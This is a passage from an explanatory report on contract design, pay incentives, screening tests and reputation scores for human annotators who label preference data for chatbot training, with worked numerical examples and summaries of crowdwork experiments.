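| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 16 | 58% | 64% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 160 | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough | 59% | 59% |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. When the same model wrote both answers, the check revealed nothing and filtering didn't help. If the company had known which annotators were attentive, the win rate would have been 67% in every row.

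A very weak second model makes careless users easy to spot, but comparisons with its obviously bad answers add little to the chatbot's training. Cai and Li got their best overall results with the moderately unequal pair. A requester with paid annotators could avoid this compromise by using very unequal models for a small share of the pairs and closely matched ones for the rest. The unequal pairs would work much like gold questions, but annotators might learn to recognise them.

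Shortcuts are a problem here too. If model A usually writes longer answers, someone who always picks the longer one will appear to be an excellent judge. The requester can reduce this risk by choosing pairs of answers of similar length, but it would have to do the same for other visible differences, such as bullet points or a confident tone. The simulation doesn't show how well that would work, because its careless users only clicked at random.

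## Setting pay when effort can only be estimated

Each check gives the requester a pass or a fail, and the requester has to set pay based on a batch of these results. The annotator skims if pay depends too little on the results, but if it depends heavily on them, a careful annotator with bad luck can lose a lot and may want higher pay to accept that risk.

### The requester's problem

Liu and colleagues describe the two sides with these payoffs:

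requester's payoff = V(η) − w

annotator's payoff = G(w) − E(η)

V(η) is what the annotator's care is worth to the requester, w is the payment, G(w) is how much the annotator values that payment, and E(η) is the cost of their effort. The requester looks for the payment rule that gives it the highest expected payoff, subject to two conditions:

- **Acceptance:** the annotator expects to do at least as well as they would by turning the work down. Economists call the value of that alternative the outside option, U₀.
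- **Incentive:** the effort the requester is counting on is also the effort that gives the annotator the highest expected payoff.

If the requester could see effort, it would need to satisfy only the acceptance condition. Suppose effort η on a batch of labels costs the annotator 2η² dollars, the annotator could earn $10 elsewhere in the same time, and the requester wants η = 0.9. The effort costs 2 × 0.81 = $1.62, so the requester would offer $11.62 for η = 0.9 and nothing for less. This is the first-best outcome if, at η = 0.9, one more percentage point of effort is worth 3.6 cents to the requester, which is what it costs the annotator.

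### Paying for each check passed

A linear contract adds an amount for each check passed to the base pay:

w = a + b × (share of checks passed)

Here a is the base pay and b, the slope, is what the annotator would earn on top of it by passing every check. An annotator expects to pass a share (1 + cη)/2, where c is the signal strength of the check. A small increase in effort therefore raises their expected pay by bc/2 per unit and costs them E′(η) per unit, where E′ is the rate at which the cost of effort rises. An annotator who is indifferent to risk cares only about expected pay, so they raise their effort until the two are equal. To get a particular η, the requester sets:

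b = 2E′(η)/c

It then chooses the base pay that makes the annotator just willing to accept:

a = U₀ + E(η) − b(1 + cη)/2

In the example, E′(η) is 4η, or 3.6 at the target. The table compares a strong check with a weak one:

| | c = 0.98 | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, b | $7.35 | $18.00 |
| Expected share of checks passed | 94.1% | 68% |
| Base pay, a | $4.71 | −$0.62 |
| Expected total pay | $11.62 | $11.62 |
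| Typical variation in pay with 20 checks | $0.39 | $1.88 |

The expected pay is the same as when the requester could see effort. In both columns it is $8.38 + $3.60 × η, so taking more care raises the annotator's expected pay, much as higher quality raises pay in the vehicle scheme. This holds even with a single check. Luck makes the actual payment vary, but an annotator who is indifferent to risk doesn't need compensation for that.

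Either contract gives the annotator the following choices:

| Effort, η | Expected pay | Cost of effort | Left for the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.38 | $0 | $8.38 |
| 0.5 | $10.18 | $0.50 | $9.68 |
| 0.8 | $11.26 | $1.28 | $9.98 |
| 0.9 | $11.62 | $1.62 | $10.00 |
| 1 | $11.98 | $2.00 | $9.98 |

An annotator who flips a coin for every pair earns less than the $10 available elsewhere, but one who works at 0.8 instead of 0.9 loses only 2 cents. The theory assumes that people notice such small differences, and many probably won't. The contract is therefore better at deterring gross carelessness than at holding anyone to exactly 0.9.

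The requester also has to know c. Suppose it writes the first contract believing c is 0.98, but careful people change their minds more often than it thought and c is really 0.8. The annotator's best effort then falls to about 0.73, leaving them $9.46 after the cost of effort. They could get $10 elsewhere, so they should turn the work down, and one who accepts by mistake may not come back for a second batch.

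### When pay cannot be negative

With the weak check, the base pay is −$0.62, so an annotator would have to pay 62 cents to start work and then earn it back by passing checks. If the requester can't charge people to work, the lowest base pay it can offer is zero. It still needs a slope of $18 to get η = 0.9, so expected pay rises to 18 × 0.68 = $12.24, which is 62 cents more than the annotator would have accepted. In this example, with a target of 0.9, the annotator gets a surplus whenever the check is weaker than about c = 0.43.

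The requester could avoid the surplus by aiming slightly lower. At η = 0.85, the base pay is about 5 cents, so there is no surplus, and the drop in effort costs the requester only about half a cent on net. Paying 62 cents more to prevent that drop would be a mistake.

With several checks, the requester can also change the shape of the contract. Over 20 checks, a slope of $18 is 90 cents per pass. The requester can recover the 62 cents without ever making pay negative by paying 28 cents for the first pass and 90 cents for each later one. Only someone who fails all 20 checks avoids the 62-cent reduction, and even someone who answers by coin flip fails them all only about once in a million batches.

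This works less well when the annotator has poor alternatives. With an outside option of $2 instead of $10, the base pay would be −$8.62, so the contract would start paying only at the tenth pass. Coin-flippers reach ten passes out of 20 more often than not, so they collect some of the money meant for careful annotators, and the requester has to raise the pay per pass to compensate. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) identifies conditions under which a contract of this shape, with zero pay for low results and then a straight-line rise, is the best one.

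### Annotators who dislike risk

Most people would rather have $11.62 for certain than a payment that averages $11.62 but might be $9. In the model, such a person has a G(w) that curves, so that each extra dollar is worth a little less to them than the one before. They accept a risky contract only if the average payment is higher. The extra amount, the risk premium, is roughly:

½ × r × (variance of pay)

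Here r measures how much the person dislikes risk. Someone with r = 0.1 would give up about 5 cents to avoid tossing a coin for $1.

Under the linear contract, the variance of pay over n checks is E′(η)²/(nI), where:

I = c²/(1 − c²η²)

The Fisher information I measures how sharply the result of one check responds to a small change in effort. At η = 0.9, I is 4.32 for the strong check and 0.18 for the weak one. With 20 checks and r = 0.1, the risk premium is less than 1 cent for the strong check and about 18 cents for the weak one. The requester would need about 24 times as many weak checks to bring the premium down to the strong check's level.

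In the risk-neutral example, a weak check with a steep pay slope does as well as a strong check with a gentle one. If annotators dislike risk, the steep slope costs the requester money, which is a practical reason to spend on better checks even if average effort wouldn't change.

### Bonuses and the drift towards the pass mark

Requesters often use a simpler contract, with a base payment and a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark. With 100 checks and c = 0.98, the least risky bonus that keeps the annotator at η = 0.9 is $2.07 for passing at least 90 checks, on top of base pay of $9.62. An annotator at that level passes about 94 checks on average and gets the bonus about 97% of the time.

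If the requester keeps this contract but raises the number of checks to 1,000, with a pass mark of 900, the annotator's effort falls rather than rises. Someone who works at 0.9 would pass about 941 checks and almost never fall below 900, so part of their effort is wasted. Their best choice is now about 0.86, which still earns the bonus about 99% of the time. With even more checks, their effort would approach 0.82, the level at which they would pass 90% on average.

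Liu and colleagues explain this with a bell-shaped curve that shows the gain from a little more effort at each level of effort. The curve peaks near the pass mark, because an annotator far above or below the mark gains almost nothing by trying harder. The annotator settles on the high-effort side of the curve, where the gain from a little more effort equals its cost. More checks narrow the curve and move this point closer to the mark, with the distance shrinking in proportion to √(log n/n), where n is the number of checks.

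To keep effort at 0.9, the requester has to raise the pass mark as it adds checks. A careful annotator therefore always works fairly close to the line, and their chance of missing the bonus falls slowly. The table shows the least risky bonus for each number of checks, with the risk premium for r = 0.1:

| Checks | Pass mark | Bonus | Chance of missing it at η = 0.9 | Risk premium, bonus | Risk premium, linear |
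|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | $2.07 | 3.4% | 0.70 cents | 0.15 cents |
| 1,000 | 924 | $1.73 | 1.2% | 0.17 cents | 0.015 cents |

Making ten times as many checks cuts the linear contract's premium by a factor of ten and the bonus contract's by a factor of about four. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, the requester's shortfall from first-best shrinks as 1/n under a linear contract and as 1/√(n log n) under a bonus contract. They also prove that no contract can beat the 1/n rate, although some other contract might do better than a linear one by a constant factor.

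The rate is slower because the bonus can't keep shrinking as checks are added. It must be worth at least the $1.62 of effort it pays for, or the annotator would do better to flip coins and forgo it. The risk therefore falls only as fast as the chance of missing the bonus. The chance of landing exactly on the pass mark is proportional to 1/n, and about √(n/log n) of the scores below it are nearly as likely, so the chance of missing the bonus is roughly proportional to 1/√(n log n).

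Liu, Cai and colleagues later extended the bonus result from pass-or-fail checks to a broad class of statistical estimates of effort. So a requester who pays a fixed bonus for meeting a cut-off can't avoid the slow rate by replacing the count of passes with a cleverer score.

#### Why an older result favours bonuses

*Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) gives the opposite advice. As the number of signals n grows, a bonus contract approaches first-best, the outcome when the employer can see effort, exponentially fast, which is the best possible rate in the paper's model. With a linear contract, the gap shrinks only at a rate of 1/n. In one example, the employer must pay at least 16.1 for the effort it wants even if it can see that effort. With 20 noisy signals of effort, the best linear contract costs about 0.65 more than that, and a well-chosen bonus costs less than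 0.004 more.

The model lets the worker choose only from a finite list of effort levels. Suppose an annotator's effort must be either 0.9 or 0. The requester can then offer a $1.70 bonus for reaching a lenient pass mark, such as 70 out of 100. A careful annotator practically never misses it, and one who guesses at random reaches it about four times in 100,000. The careful annotator therefore bears almost no risk, and the bonus is large enough to make 0.9 the better choice.

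If the same annotator can choose any level of effort, they lower it to about 0.54. That is enough to pass about 95% of the time, and it costs them much less than $1.62. Frick and colleagues recognised that their exponential rate would not hold if effort could vary continuously, and they left that case open. Liu and colleagues' result covers that case and fits labelling better, since an annotator can skim one pair in ten as easily as all of them.

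A finite list may still be realistic for some kinds of cheating. An annotator who hands the whole batch to a chatbot has made a nearly all-or-nothing choice, and a lenient pass mark on a check for chatbot use would be sensible. Leniency also seems to be common. Frick and colleagues cite a survey of firms that pay bonuses, in which the most common answer was that 75% to 100% of workers received one.

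Their model can also help decide which checks to buy. When there is plenty of data, a check that careful workers pass 99% of the time and careless workers fail 80% of the time is more valuable for setting pay than one with those two rates swapped, because it rarely costs a careful worker their bonus. The two checks are equally good for learning who is careful.

The case for leniency weakens when the lowest possible pay is already better than the worker's alternative, because letting careless workers pass then raises the surplus the employer has to leave to workers. Frick and colleagues show that, with two effort levels, the best cut-off then balances the two kinds of mistake, and the outcome approaches first-best more slowly, though still exponentially. If workers can change their effort T times during the period, the rate is divided by T.

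#### Which contract to use

For a single small batch, the choice between the two contracts hardly matters. In the table above, their risk premiums differ by about half a cent on a payment of $11.62. The premiums differ much more between strong and weak checks. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, based on four public preference datasets, linear contracts closed the gap to first-best faster than bonuses did, and better checks generally reduced the gap for both.

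The linear contract has practical advantages even if nobody dislikes risk. Its slope stays the same however many checks the requester runs, whereas a bonus needs a new pass mark whenever that number changes. It also gives annotators the same reason to be careful on the next pair whether they have started well or badly. Under a bonus contract, an annotator who realises they can no longer reach the mark has no reason to keep trying.

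### What higher pay did to quality in online work

These contracts depend on money motivating people to work more carefully. Mason and Watts tested this in 2009 with two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. This was probably because of anchoring, where workers who received more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid.

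Their result is mainly about the level of pay, whereas the contracts above tie pay to quality. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested the two separately. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. They offered everyone 50 cents. Some workers were offered nothing more, some received an extra $1 whatever they did, and some could earn the extra $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.

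Workers with the quality bonus and workers with the unconditional dollar both found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those without any extra payment. Workers cost an average of $0.97 each with the quality bonus and $1.50 each with the unconditional dollar, so each additional mistake found cost about 36 cents with the bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional dollar.

Ho and colleagues suggest that the unconditional payment helped because workers never saw it as fully unconditional, since a requester on Mechanical Turk can reject work and refuse to pay. To test this, they told half the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their base pay. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes. The payment's effect still seems odd given Mason and Watts' result, but Ho and colleagues argue that in earlier experiments the tasks were easy or the instructions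 made clear what was acceptable, so higher pay gave workers less reason to do more.

An annotator may treat base pay as something they could lose, even if the contract guarantees it. Making base pay truly safe is fairer, but the requester should then expect to need a stronger reward for quality.

#### How large and how hard to get

In further experiments with a fixed bonus of $1, thresholds of 25% and 75% produced similar improvements of 1.1 and 1.2 mistakes. A threshold of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers thought it was out of reach and gave up. The exact threshold seems to have mattered less than the theory suggests.

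Workers told to find 25% of the mistakes in an article found 1.9 more than workers told to find five, even though the article had 20 mistakes and the two targets were the same. The 25% group didn't know the total, so they may have aimed high to be safe. A requester could get a similar effect by not saying exactly how many checks there are, although annotators who learn how lenient the threshold is would presumably adjust.

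The size of the bonus also mattered. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect, and each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found, with diminishing returns. Bonus size may explain some conflicting results. Yin, Chen and Sun found in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues point out, about a study with similar results, that even the smallest bonus may already be large enough if every bonus is several times the base pay and no group goes without one. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* compared fourteen schemes and found little variation in their effects, but its bonuses were only 3 cents on a base of 30.

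A very small bonus can even lower performance. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which students answered fewer IQ questions correctly for a tiny reward than for none. The linear contract above risks the same effect, since the difference between η = 0.8 and η = 0.9 is worth 2 cents to the annotator. A requester might do better to run fewer, larger reviews in which that difference comes to several dollars.

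Encouraging workers costs less than paying them for performance, but it may not help. In a large online experiment reported in *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, telling workers beforehand that they were expected to do well reduced their output by about 5% and did not affect quality. Setting specific goals changed neither output nor quality, while performance pay strongly increased output.

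#### Tasks where effort makes no difference

Ho and colleagues tried quality bonuses on three other tasks. In one, 800 workers had the chance to judge whether pairs of pictures were identical. Those who could earn $1 for getting 80% right did better than every other group, including one with a guaranteed $1.50. But bonuses made no clear difference when 220 workers transcribed handwriting, or when 400 transcribed short recordings of people with strong accents.

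The handwriting was easy, and workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75.4% right on the recordings, but there they probably either understood a word or didn't, and listening harder didn't help. Workers who spent longer on either transcription task did no better, while each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found.

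Preference labelling probably includes some tasks where extra time improves the work and others where it doesn't. Checking a long answer for a false medical claim is much like proofreading, so more time should help. Choosing between two good poems may be more like making out a strong accent, where more time helps less. Ho and colleagues recommend running a pilot with fixed pay to see whether people who spend longer do better work. A requester could do this separately for each type of prompt and offer quality pay only where extra time improves the work.

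There is less direct evidence on preference labels. The gold-question experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues offered everyone the same bonus terms, so it can't show how different terms affect annotators' work. A test of pay would randomly assign annotators to a flat payment, a linear contract or a bonus, all with the same average cost. Ho and colleagues had about 170 workers in each group and found a difference of 1.3 mistakes in 20, so a pilot with a few dozen annotators is unlikely to give a clear answer.

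### Paying for investigation and for an honest report

So far the annotator has chosen only how much care to take, but they also choose what to report, and this can defeat the contract. If the requester combines self-consistency checks with the linear contract for c = 0.98, an annotator who always picks the longer answer earns $12.05 with no effort, while a careful annotator earns $11.62 on average and puts in effort valued at $1.62.

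Shao and Fang (2025), in *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, study a contract for an agent who first decides how hard to investigate a question and then what to report. The contract has to reward both steps. A harder investigation costs more and is more likely to find the truth. Pay can't be negative, and both sides are indifferent to risk.

If the employer eventually learns the truth, it can do no better than to pay only for correct reports. Paying for a wrong report would reward guessing or tempt the agent to misreport. The employer therefore pays nothing extra for honesty. It still has to decide how much to pay for each correct answer, and the amounts should usually differ.

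For example, a pharmacist has to say which of two answers describes a drug interaction correctly. Before anyone looks it up, answer A has a 60% chance of being right. Looking it up costs the pharmacist $5 and always settles the question. If the requester pays the same amount for any correct report, it must offer $12.50 for looking it up to earn the pharmacist as much as guessing A. Either choice would then earn $7.50 on average, after subtracting the $5 cost of looking it up.

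The requester can do better by paying $8.33 for a correct A and $12.50 for a correct B. Always guessing A now earns 0.6 × $8.33 = $5, and always guessing B earns 0.4 × $12.50 = $5. Looking up the answer earns $10 on average, or $5 after costs. The pharmacist is again just willing to look it up, but the average payment has fallen from $12.50 to $10. The less likely answer has to pay more because otherwise nobody would bother to look for it.

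The pharmacist still keeps $5 more than the investigation costs, because a guess can earn the payment and the requester can't fine them for a wrong one. A question with more possible answers would reduce this surplus. With four equally likely answers, the requester pays an average of $6.67 for the same $5 investigation. A choice between two answers leaves the largest surplus, so it may be cheaper to ask a pharmacist which of four claims is false than which of two answers is better.

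#### When the employer never learns the truth

In Shao and Fang's second model, the employer sees only a noisy result that depends on both the report and the truth, much as an investor sees share prices after following a consultant's advice. Their contract pays a bonus if the result falls within a narrow window around what the employer would expect from a true report. A result well above or below the window earns nothing, since either suggests that the report was wrong.

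A narrower window separates true reports from false ones more sharply but makes the bonus rarer, so each bonus has to be larger. Under the model's assumptions about the noise, the contract's cost approaches that of the cheapest contract that induces honest reports as the maximum bonus, B, increases, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/B. In simulations with five possible truths, the cost came close to this minimum when B was large. The model doesn't account for people who dislike risk, who would find a large, rare bonus unappealing.

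In this model, the employer may also have to pay more for honest reports. Shao and Fang give an example with four possible truths and an investigation that costs 1. The cheapest contract that always gets an honest report pays 5/3 on average. Another contract pays 2/25 less, or about 5%, but the agent then reports falsely in one of the four cases. The employer loses nothing because that false report produces the same result as the true one. If false reports are harmful enough in every case, the best contract is one that always gets an honest report.

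A requester could accept the cheaper contract if it wants labels only to improve a chatbot, but not if it gives annotators the authority to decide how the chatbot should behave, because it has then promised to follow their honest choices.

Preference labels only partly fit this framework. A requester can pay for correct answers to factual questions, but on a matter of taste the correct answer is what the annotator actually prefers, and no later event reveals it. The finished model can't serve as the noisy result either, because one annotator's labels barely affect it.

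## Reputation scores as a screen and as an incentive

A contract that pays for one batch of labels doesn't affect whether the annotator gets another, but a reputation score based on past batches can. The requester can use the score as a screen, to stop buying from people who seem careless, and as an incentive, because it gives annotators who want more work a reason to label carefully.

### What goes into the score

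SPAD scores a vehicle's behaviour as follows:

score = a/(a + γb)

The score is a/(a + γb), where a is one plus the vehicle's good record, b is one plus its bad record, and γ (gamma) is a penalty factor that Wang and colleagues set at 1.2. Older entries count for less. Ignoring age, nine good entries and one bad one give a = 10 and b = 2, so the score is 10/12.4, or 0.81. A newcomer has a = b = 1 and scores 1/2.2, or 0.45.

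The penalty factor has little effect. Without it, the score of 0.81 would be 0.83. The penalty also never changes how annotators rank, because the score depends only on the ratio of a to b. A cut-off of 0.45 with the penalty admits the same people as a cut-off of about 0.495 without it.

A SPAD vehicle earns credit for successful reports and time without an offence, but not for data that someone has checked and found accurate. If each round counts as one unit of time, a vehicle that has just committed its first recorded offence scores 0.29. Its score rises to 0.45 after one round without an offence and to 0.81 after nine.

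Undetected carelessness therefore improves an annotator's score. Someone who skims for 50 rounds without being caught reaches 0.98, the same as someone who reads every pair. Subscribers may complain about a vehicle, but nobody is likely to complain about a single preference label.

A requester should therefore ignore quiet time and count only checks, with a good entry for each pass and a bad one for each failure. After 100 checks, typical scores would be:

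| Care, η | Score with strong checks (c = 0.98) | Score with weak checks (c = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

An annotator who labels by coin flip stays at the newcomer's score, because their passes and failures balance. A fully careful annotator on a project with weak checks scores lower than a half-careful one on a project with strong checks. A vendor that combines results from several projects into one score should therefore compare each annotator with others who faced the same checks, so that it doesn't reward people for the projects they happened to get.

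### How many careful people a screen rejects

Suppose 100 of a requester's 1,000 annotators are careless, and its test misclassifies 5% of the careless annotators and 5% of the careful ones. The test flags 95 careless annotators and 45 careful ones, so about a third of its flags are false. If only 20 of the 1,000 were careless, it would flag 19 of them and 49 careful annotators, and 72% of its flags would be false.

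Testing the flagged people again helps a great deal if their bad results were due to luck:

| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 900 | 100 |
| Flagged once | 45 | 95 |
| Flagged again on a second test | 2 | 90 |

Regular reviews make the problem worse. With a 5% chance of a false flag each month, a requester that removed people at the first flag would lose 46% of its careful annotators within a year. If it waited for two flags in a row, it would lose fewer than 3% of its careful annotators and still remove 90% of the careless ones within two months.

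Fan and colleagues' vehicle scheme uses a similar idea, with a penalty that grows quickly over the first few bad contributions in a row and then levels off. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which designs reputation penalties for AI agents that sell products online, instead forgives complaints up to a rate slightly above what noise alone would produce. For an annotator who passes 99% of checks when careful, the requester could forgive one failure in every 20 checks. A careful annotator would then have a 1.7% chance of a penalty, compared with 18% if every failure counted. A half-careful annotator would avoid a penalty only about 2% of the time.

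Many requesters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk have long screened workers by approval rating, the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted, and admit only those rated at least 95%. In the early 2010s, workers above that threshold rarely failed simple attention checks, while about a third of those below it failed at least one. Adding such checks did not noticeably improve the highly rated workers' answers. Requesters can therefore do somewhat less checking when workers have good records, but this doesn't show that the rating made anyone more careful, since careful people may simply have earned better ratings.

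### Honest annotators with unusual tastes

A second test corrects for bad luck but not for honest disagreement, because a labeler who prefers short answers will disagree with a requester who prefers long ones on every test.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement on each task and a score of 6 out of 7 for the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. The researchers also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging, because they wanted a team that could recognise many kinds of sensitive speech. The final choice was subjective, so scoring below 75% did not automatically rule a candidate out.

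Suppose length decides which answer people prefer in a fifth of the pairs. A candidate who prefers short answers disagrees with the researchers on all of those pairs and agrees on 85% of the rest, so the candidate's overall agreement is 68%. An equally careful candidate who shares the researchers' taste for long answers agrees on all of the length-decided pairs and scores 88%. A 75% cutoff would reject the first candidate and hire the second.

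Screening out people who disagree with the majority changes the reward model's scores. On a pair where 73% of the public prefers the long answer, the reward model should score that answer 1 point higher than the short one. If the screen removes half of the people who prefer the short answer, 84% of the remaining labels favour the long one and the gap grows to 1.7 points. The labels would look cleaner because people agreed more often, but they would describe the public less accurately.

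High agreement is hard to reach even for researchers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, reports that researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons. Agreement rose to about 80% on the easiest comparisons and about 95% on those they had discussed. On the hardest pairs, they would have failed a 75% agreement test against one another. The researchers also tried excluding workers with lower agreement rates, but this did not help. Taking the majority choice of three workers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

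The requester's own standard may change too. The InstructGPT researchers told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A label that followed the first instructions could be wrong under the second. A requester that changes its instructions should start a new record, or at least stop counting failures under the old instructions.

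A low agreement rate is a fair reason to exclude people only if their job is to reproduce the designers' judgements. If their labels are meant to represent the public and a minority has very different preferences, Coyne suggests it may be right to weight labels by group membership. A requester can often recognise honest dissenters because they pass factual gold questions and make the same choices when a comparison is repeated.

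### When future work makes care worthwhile

A reputation score can screen annotators even if none of them change their behaviour. It works as an incentive only if annotators stand to lose more from a low score than they gain by skimming.

Let r be the annotator's surplus from a batch, which is their pay minus the cost of careful work and what they could earn elsewhere. Skimming one batch saves them g, but with probability d the requester catches them and never hires them again. Let β be the weight they give to the next batch relative to this one. β is lower if they are impatient or if the project might end.

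The future work they stand to lose is worth:

βr + β²r + β³r + … = βr/(1 − β)

Care therefore pays if:

g ≤ dβr/(1 − β)

The ratio β/(1 − β) acts as a count of future batches. It is 9 when β is 0.9, but only 1 when β is 0.5. If skimming saves $2, the annotator needs this much surplus on each batch to make care worthwhile:

| Weight on the next batch, β | Future batches, in effect | Surplus needed if d = 0.1 | Surplus needed if d = 0.5 |
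|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| 0.9 | 9 | $2.22 | $0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | $20.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | $80.00 | $16.00 |

A vendor needs only a small surplus if it can offer steady work for years, but even a large surplus may not be enough on projects as short as Katya's. Uncertainty can also push people to work more without making them more careful. According to 凤凰网, the shock of losing that project led Katya to accept the next one and keep working until she had to sleep.

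#### What happens when the requester cuts pay

The cheapest contract in the previous section paid $11.62 on average, which covered $1.62 of effort and the $10 the annotator could earn elsewhere. That leaves no surplus, so r is zero. The annotator would lose nothing if a bad score ended the work, so the score would give them no incentive. A requester that pays no surplus has to rely entirely on paying for results.

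It could instead pay a flat rate and rely on the threat of removal, but then false flags matter as well. If the requester wrongly removes a careful annotator with probability f after each batch, the condition becomes:

g ≤ β(d − f)r/[1 − β(1 − f)]

When careful annotators can be flagged by mistake, careful work protects them less, and the job is worth less because they may lose it anyway. With g = $2, d = 0.1 and β = 0.9, a false-flag rate of 1% raises the necessary surplus from $2.22 to $2.69, and a rate of 5% raises it to $6.44.

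The better test from the screening example catches 95% of careless people and wrongly flags 5% of careful ones. With that test and β = 0.9, a flat payment of $11.91 would deter an annotator from flipping coins. That is only 29 cents more than the average payment under the linear contract, and the pay is predictable. At β = 0.5, the flat payment would have to be $13.51. Removal also discourages small lapses less than a linear contract does, because an annotator who takes care over 80% of pairs instead of 90% will seldom be caught.

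The pressure is also uneven. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes underemployed writers, people who have lost corporate jobs, and full-time employees earning extra money in the evenings. The pressure is greatest on those with the worst alternatives, while someone with a secure day job may ignore the same threat.

#### Exclusion with a way back

Removal need not be permanent. *Reputation-based Incentive Protocols in Crowdsourcing Applications* (Zhang and van der Schaar, 2011) studies websites where requesters pay in advance. A worker gains a point after a satisfactory task and loses a point after an unsatisfactory one. A worker who gets a bad report while at the minimum score for receiving work drops to zero. They then regain one point each period, so if the minimum is eight points, they go eight periods without work.

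In the earlier example, a label pays $6 and careful reading costs $5. Suppose the annotator does one such task per period and has no other work. Skimming saves $5, and careful work leaves a surplus of $1. At β = 0.9, eight periods of exclusion cost the annotator $5.13, which is just enough to deter skimming if every bad report is correct and leads straight to exclusion. Permanent removal would cost $9, but the extra punishment is unnecessary and would be hard on annotators the requester had misjudged.

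Zhang and van der Schaar prove that a system of this kind can work only if the cost of careful work is low enough relative to the price, workers are patient enough, and reports are accurate enough. As the cost approaches the price, the surplus disappears and no set of rules can make the system work.

A vendor's fee comes out of the same surplus. When the website in the model maximises its own revenue, it leaves workers the smallest share of the price that still makes careful work worthwhile. That share rises when careful work takes more effort and falls when workers are more patient. The website collects its fee whether or not a worker makes an effort, but in simulations it usually earned most by keeping workers careful, because it then had to exclude fewer of them. A vendor that expected a project to end soon would have less reason to protect quality.

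### Newcomers and second accounts

If the cut-off is above 0.45, newcomers cannot get the work they need to improve their scores. A paid trial with frequent checks would give new annotators a chance to build a reputation, as the starting score does for new vehicles in Fan and colleagues' scheme.

The trial should be long enough that people who guess rarely pass it. Passing four checks in a row raises a newcomer's score from 0.45 to 0.81, but someone who flips a coin for each answer will do that one time in 16. Passing ten in a row raises the score to 0.90, and a coin-flipper will do that about once in a thousand tries. If careful people pass 99% of checks, about 90% of them will pass all ten, and the requester can offer the others a second try.

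Treating newcomers generously also helps annotators who have been caught skimming. Anyone whose score falls below the newcomer's 0.45 would do better to open a new account, so lowering a score past that point adds no real penalty. In the example with r = $2.22 and β = 0.9, permanent removal costs the annotator $20. But if they can return with a new account that costs only $5 in time and trouble, a 10% chance of detection means an expected loss of 50 cents, far less than the $2 they save by skimming.

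Licence numbers prevent this in SPAD. Labelling platforms can check identity documents, but they then hold a lot of personal information. Outlier, a platform owned by the data vendor Scale AI, requires its freelancers to send identity documents and a video of their face to a verification company called Persona. These checks are one subject of five complaints that the European privacy group noyb filed in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting, the complaints call the checks invasive and say that Outlier repeated them without explanation. Scale rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. As of early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular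 AI, 2026).

In Fan and colleagues' scheme, vehicles share data under changing pseudonyms, and only the registration authority can link a pseudonym to a real vehicle. Similarly, a vendor could verify each annotator once and give requesters only a pseudonym and the annotator's record. Requesters would know that a banned annotator could not easily return, without knowing who that annotator was.

Making it expensive to join also discourages new accounts, and unpaid training does this whether or not a vendor intends it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, lists unpaid training time among their working conditions. Three unpaid hours would cost someone who can earn $50 an hour elsewhere $150, which is a strong reason not to start again under another name. But every honest newcomer bears the same cost, and may not earn it back if the project ends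 two days later. It would be fairer to pay for the training after the first few accepted batches, or immediately if the project ends before then. A banned annotator who opened a new account would still have to wait for the money.

### Coasting on a good record

The more good results an annotator has, the less one bad result lowers their score. Suppose someone passes 900 strong checks without a failure and then starts labeling by coin flip. After another 100 checks, of which they fail 50, their lifetime score is still 0.94. A score based only on the last 100 checks would be 0.45.

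SPAD's fading is meant to prevent this, but with the published settings an entry takes about 693 rounds to lose half its weight, which is more than 13 years for an annotator reviewed once a week. A requester should choose a period short enough to notice changes as quickly as it needs to, but long enough to include the checks needed to avoid false flags. The last 50 or 100 checks should be plenty if the checks are strong, but a score based on so few weak checks would mostly reflect luck.

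Zhang and van der Schaar find the same weakness in a points system. The workers with the highest scores have the least reason to be careful, because they can lose a point without losing any work. If reports were always correct, these workers could skim occasionally and then win back the lost point without penalty. Occasional mistaken reports improve their incentives by giving them a reason to keep spare points. A requester can get the same benefit more fairly by setting the maximum score close to the minimum for receiving work, so that nobody can build up a large reserve.

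The online labour market studied in *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) shows a worker's score for the last six months more prominently than their lifetime score. This helps only if recent ratings still distinguish good work from bad.

### Why ratings rise

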